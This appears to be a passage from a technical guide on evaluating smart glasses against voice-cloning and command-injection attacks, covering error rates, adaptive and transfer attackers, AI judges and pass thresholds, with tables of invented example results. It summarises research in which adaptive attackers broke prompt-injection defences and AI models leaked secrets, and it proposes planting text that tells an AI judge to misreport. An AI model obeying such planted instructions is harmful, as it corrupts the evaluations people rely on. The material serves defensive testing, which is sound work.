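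Glasses that refuse every command would have a perfect score against attacks. Each attack result therefore needs the false rejection rate beside it, measured with the same settings and in the same noise. ISO/IEC combines the two by adding them together:

RIAPAR = IAPAR + false rejection rate

Testers should publish both the rate at which glasses accept cloned commands and the rate at which they refuse the wearer's own, not just the total. Adding the two rates treats a refused command as equally serious as a successful attack, which makes no sense for payments. Suppose one pair accepts 2% of cloned commands and refuses 20% of the wearer's, while another accepts 6% and refuses 5%. The second pair has the lower total, 11% against 22%, and would refuse one or two of a wearer's 30 daily commands instead of six, but it accepts three times as many cloned commands.

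An average false rejection rate can hide the fact that the product hardly works for some people. VAuth rejected far more commands from two quiet speakers than from anyone else when they wore its sensor on a necklace. A report should give the average and also the rates for the worst-affected wearers and for each accent and language.

### Attackers who change their methods

A voice check that blocks every attack in a test set may recognise only those attacks. Testers can find out by leaving some loudspeakers, cloning tools, rooms and people out of the data engineers use to build the check, then testing with them. When Xu and colleagues left out some types of attack in this way, all seven earlier liveness detectors became less accurate.

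Testers also need attackers who respond to the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, includes three kinds of attacker:

- **Non-adaptive:** the attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed attack.
- **Adaptive:** the attacker tries an attack on the defended agent, sees the response and improves the attack, for up to ten rounds.
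- **Transfer:** the attacker develops the attack on a different agent and then uses it on the target without any practice there.

The transfer attacker is probably the most realistic for glasses. Someone could buy the same model, enrol a friend as its owner and practise at home until a command works. On a train, they might get only one or two chances and might not hear the reply. The team can simulate this by developing the attack on one pair of glasses and measuring it on another. The adaptive attacker is still useful for finding the limits of a defence. For example, the AudioHijack detector missed far more attacks once the attacker knew about it.

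Testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading, as research on text-based AI models shows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how software and human attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It criticises the common practice of testing new defences with old prompts that worked against earlier models.

The result also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all the test secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked them all, so a ten-round test would have made it look safer than it was. A report on glasses should state how many attempts the attackers had, how many hours they spent, and whether they could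 see the logs.

The same researchers tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks. Only a filter in ordinary software, which checked the model's answers before users saw them, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.02% if those attacks were independent, but it could be much higher because the attacker built new prompts from what it had learned earlier. The result covers only leaked text, so it supports checking an assistant's tool calls with ordinary software but doesn't show how often such a check would fail on glasses.

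### Can an AI model judge the results?

Testers can find out without an AI judge whether a message reached Ana's test account, but they may want one to decide whether a planted sentence distorted the summary of a talk, because there are many ways to write a good summary. Chen and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three AI models. They acknowledge that companies may update these models, which could make the results hard to reproduce. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that all three models make.

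A small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the result when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate is 2%, the judge will report

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If the true rate is 60%, it will report 56%, which is close enough for most purposes.

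To measure these errors, two people can score a random sample of the trials without seeing the judge's verdicts or each other's. If s is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and f is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, the team can correct the rate:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

The sample has to include enough successful attacks to estimate s, and for the most harmful actions, people should check every apparent success. The judge may also follow instructions in the transcript it is scoring. To test for this, the team can plant a sentence that tells the judge to report that the attack failed.

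### Pass criteria

The team should set its pass criteria before testing so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. Google did something similar for phones. According to the Android Developers Blog (2018), false acceptance and false rejection rates are poor measures of resistance to attack because neither accounts for an active attacker. Google therefore introduced the spoof and impostor acceptance rates and used them to separate strong biometrics from weak ones.

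Biometric Update's *Android P to require 7 percent FAR standard for authentication* reported that the line between strong and weak biometrics was 7%, and that a weak biometric could unlock a phone but not authorise certain payments. The 7% was the acceptance rate for spoofs and impostors, not the false acceptance rate (FAR) given in the headline. Android now has three classes, with overall spoof acceptance rates of up to 7%, 20% and 30%. Biometrics in the weaker classes can do less, and apps can't use the weakest class at all. All three classes must meet the same limits of 10% for false rejections and one in 50,000 for false acceptances.

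Glasses need stricter limits for serious actions, because a bystander can attack without holding the device. If each attempt had a 7% chance of success, an attacker would have a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 77% chance in 20. The limits below are suggestions based on the ranking of actions by harm. They apply to completed actions, so a maker can meet them with a better voice check, a tap on the frame or both. The result for each action is that of the attack type with the highest upper bound.

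| Action | Highest acceptable upper 95% bound per attempt | Independent trials needed if none succeeds | Chance of success in three attempts at that limit | Highest acceptable false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, volume, timers | No limit | None | Not applicable | No check needed |
| Photos that stay on the wearer's devices | 20% | 14 | 49% | 5% |
| Messages and calls | 5% | 59 | 14% | 5% |
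| Payments and door locks | 1% | 299 | 3% | 10% |

The next table uses invented figures to show how a team could report its results for glasses that check who is speaking. For each stage, it gives the number of commands that got that far. In the first three rows, every trial used a different voice. In the payment row, the team cloned the voices of 60 owners and played five commands in each voice.

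| Attack and action | Trials | Woke the glasses | Words understood | Passed the wearer check | Action completed | Upper 95% bound | Wearer's own commands refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's voice from 1 m, photo | 60 | 49 | 46 | 2 | 2 | 10% | 4% | Pass |
| Stranger's voice from 1 m, message | 60 | 48 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 10% | 4% | Fail |
| Recording of the owner from 50 cm, message | 60 | 55 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% | 4% | Pass |
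| Clone of the owner from 50 cm, payment | 300 | 282 | 270 | 1 | 0 | 1.8% | 8% | Fail |

The stranger's voice had the same success rate for photos and messages, but the device met the limit for photos and failed the stricter one for messages. It also failed for payments, even though no payment attack succeeded, because 300 trials with 60 owners count as only about 167 independent trials if ρ is 0.2. Playing more commands for the same 60 owners wouldn't be enough, since the effective number of trials would never quite reach the 300 needed. With five commands per owner, the team would need about 108 owners. The maker may find it cheaper to require a tap on an unlocked phone for payments than to prove that its voice check almost never fails.
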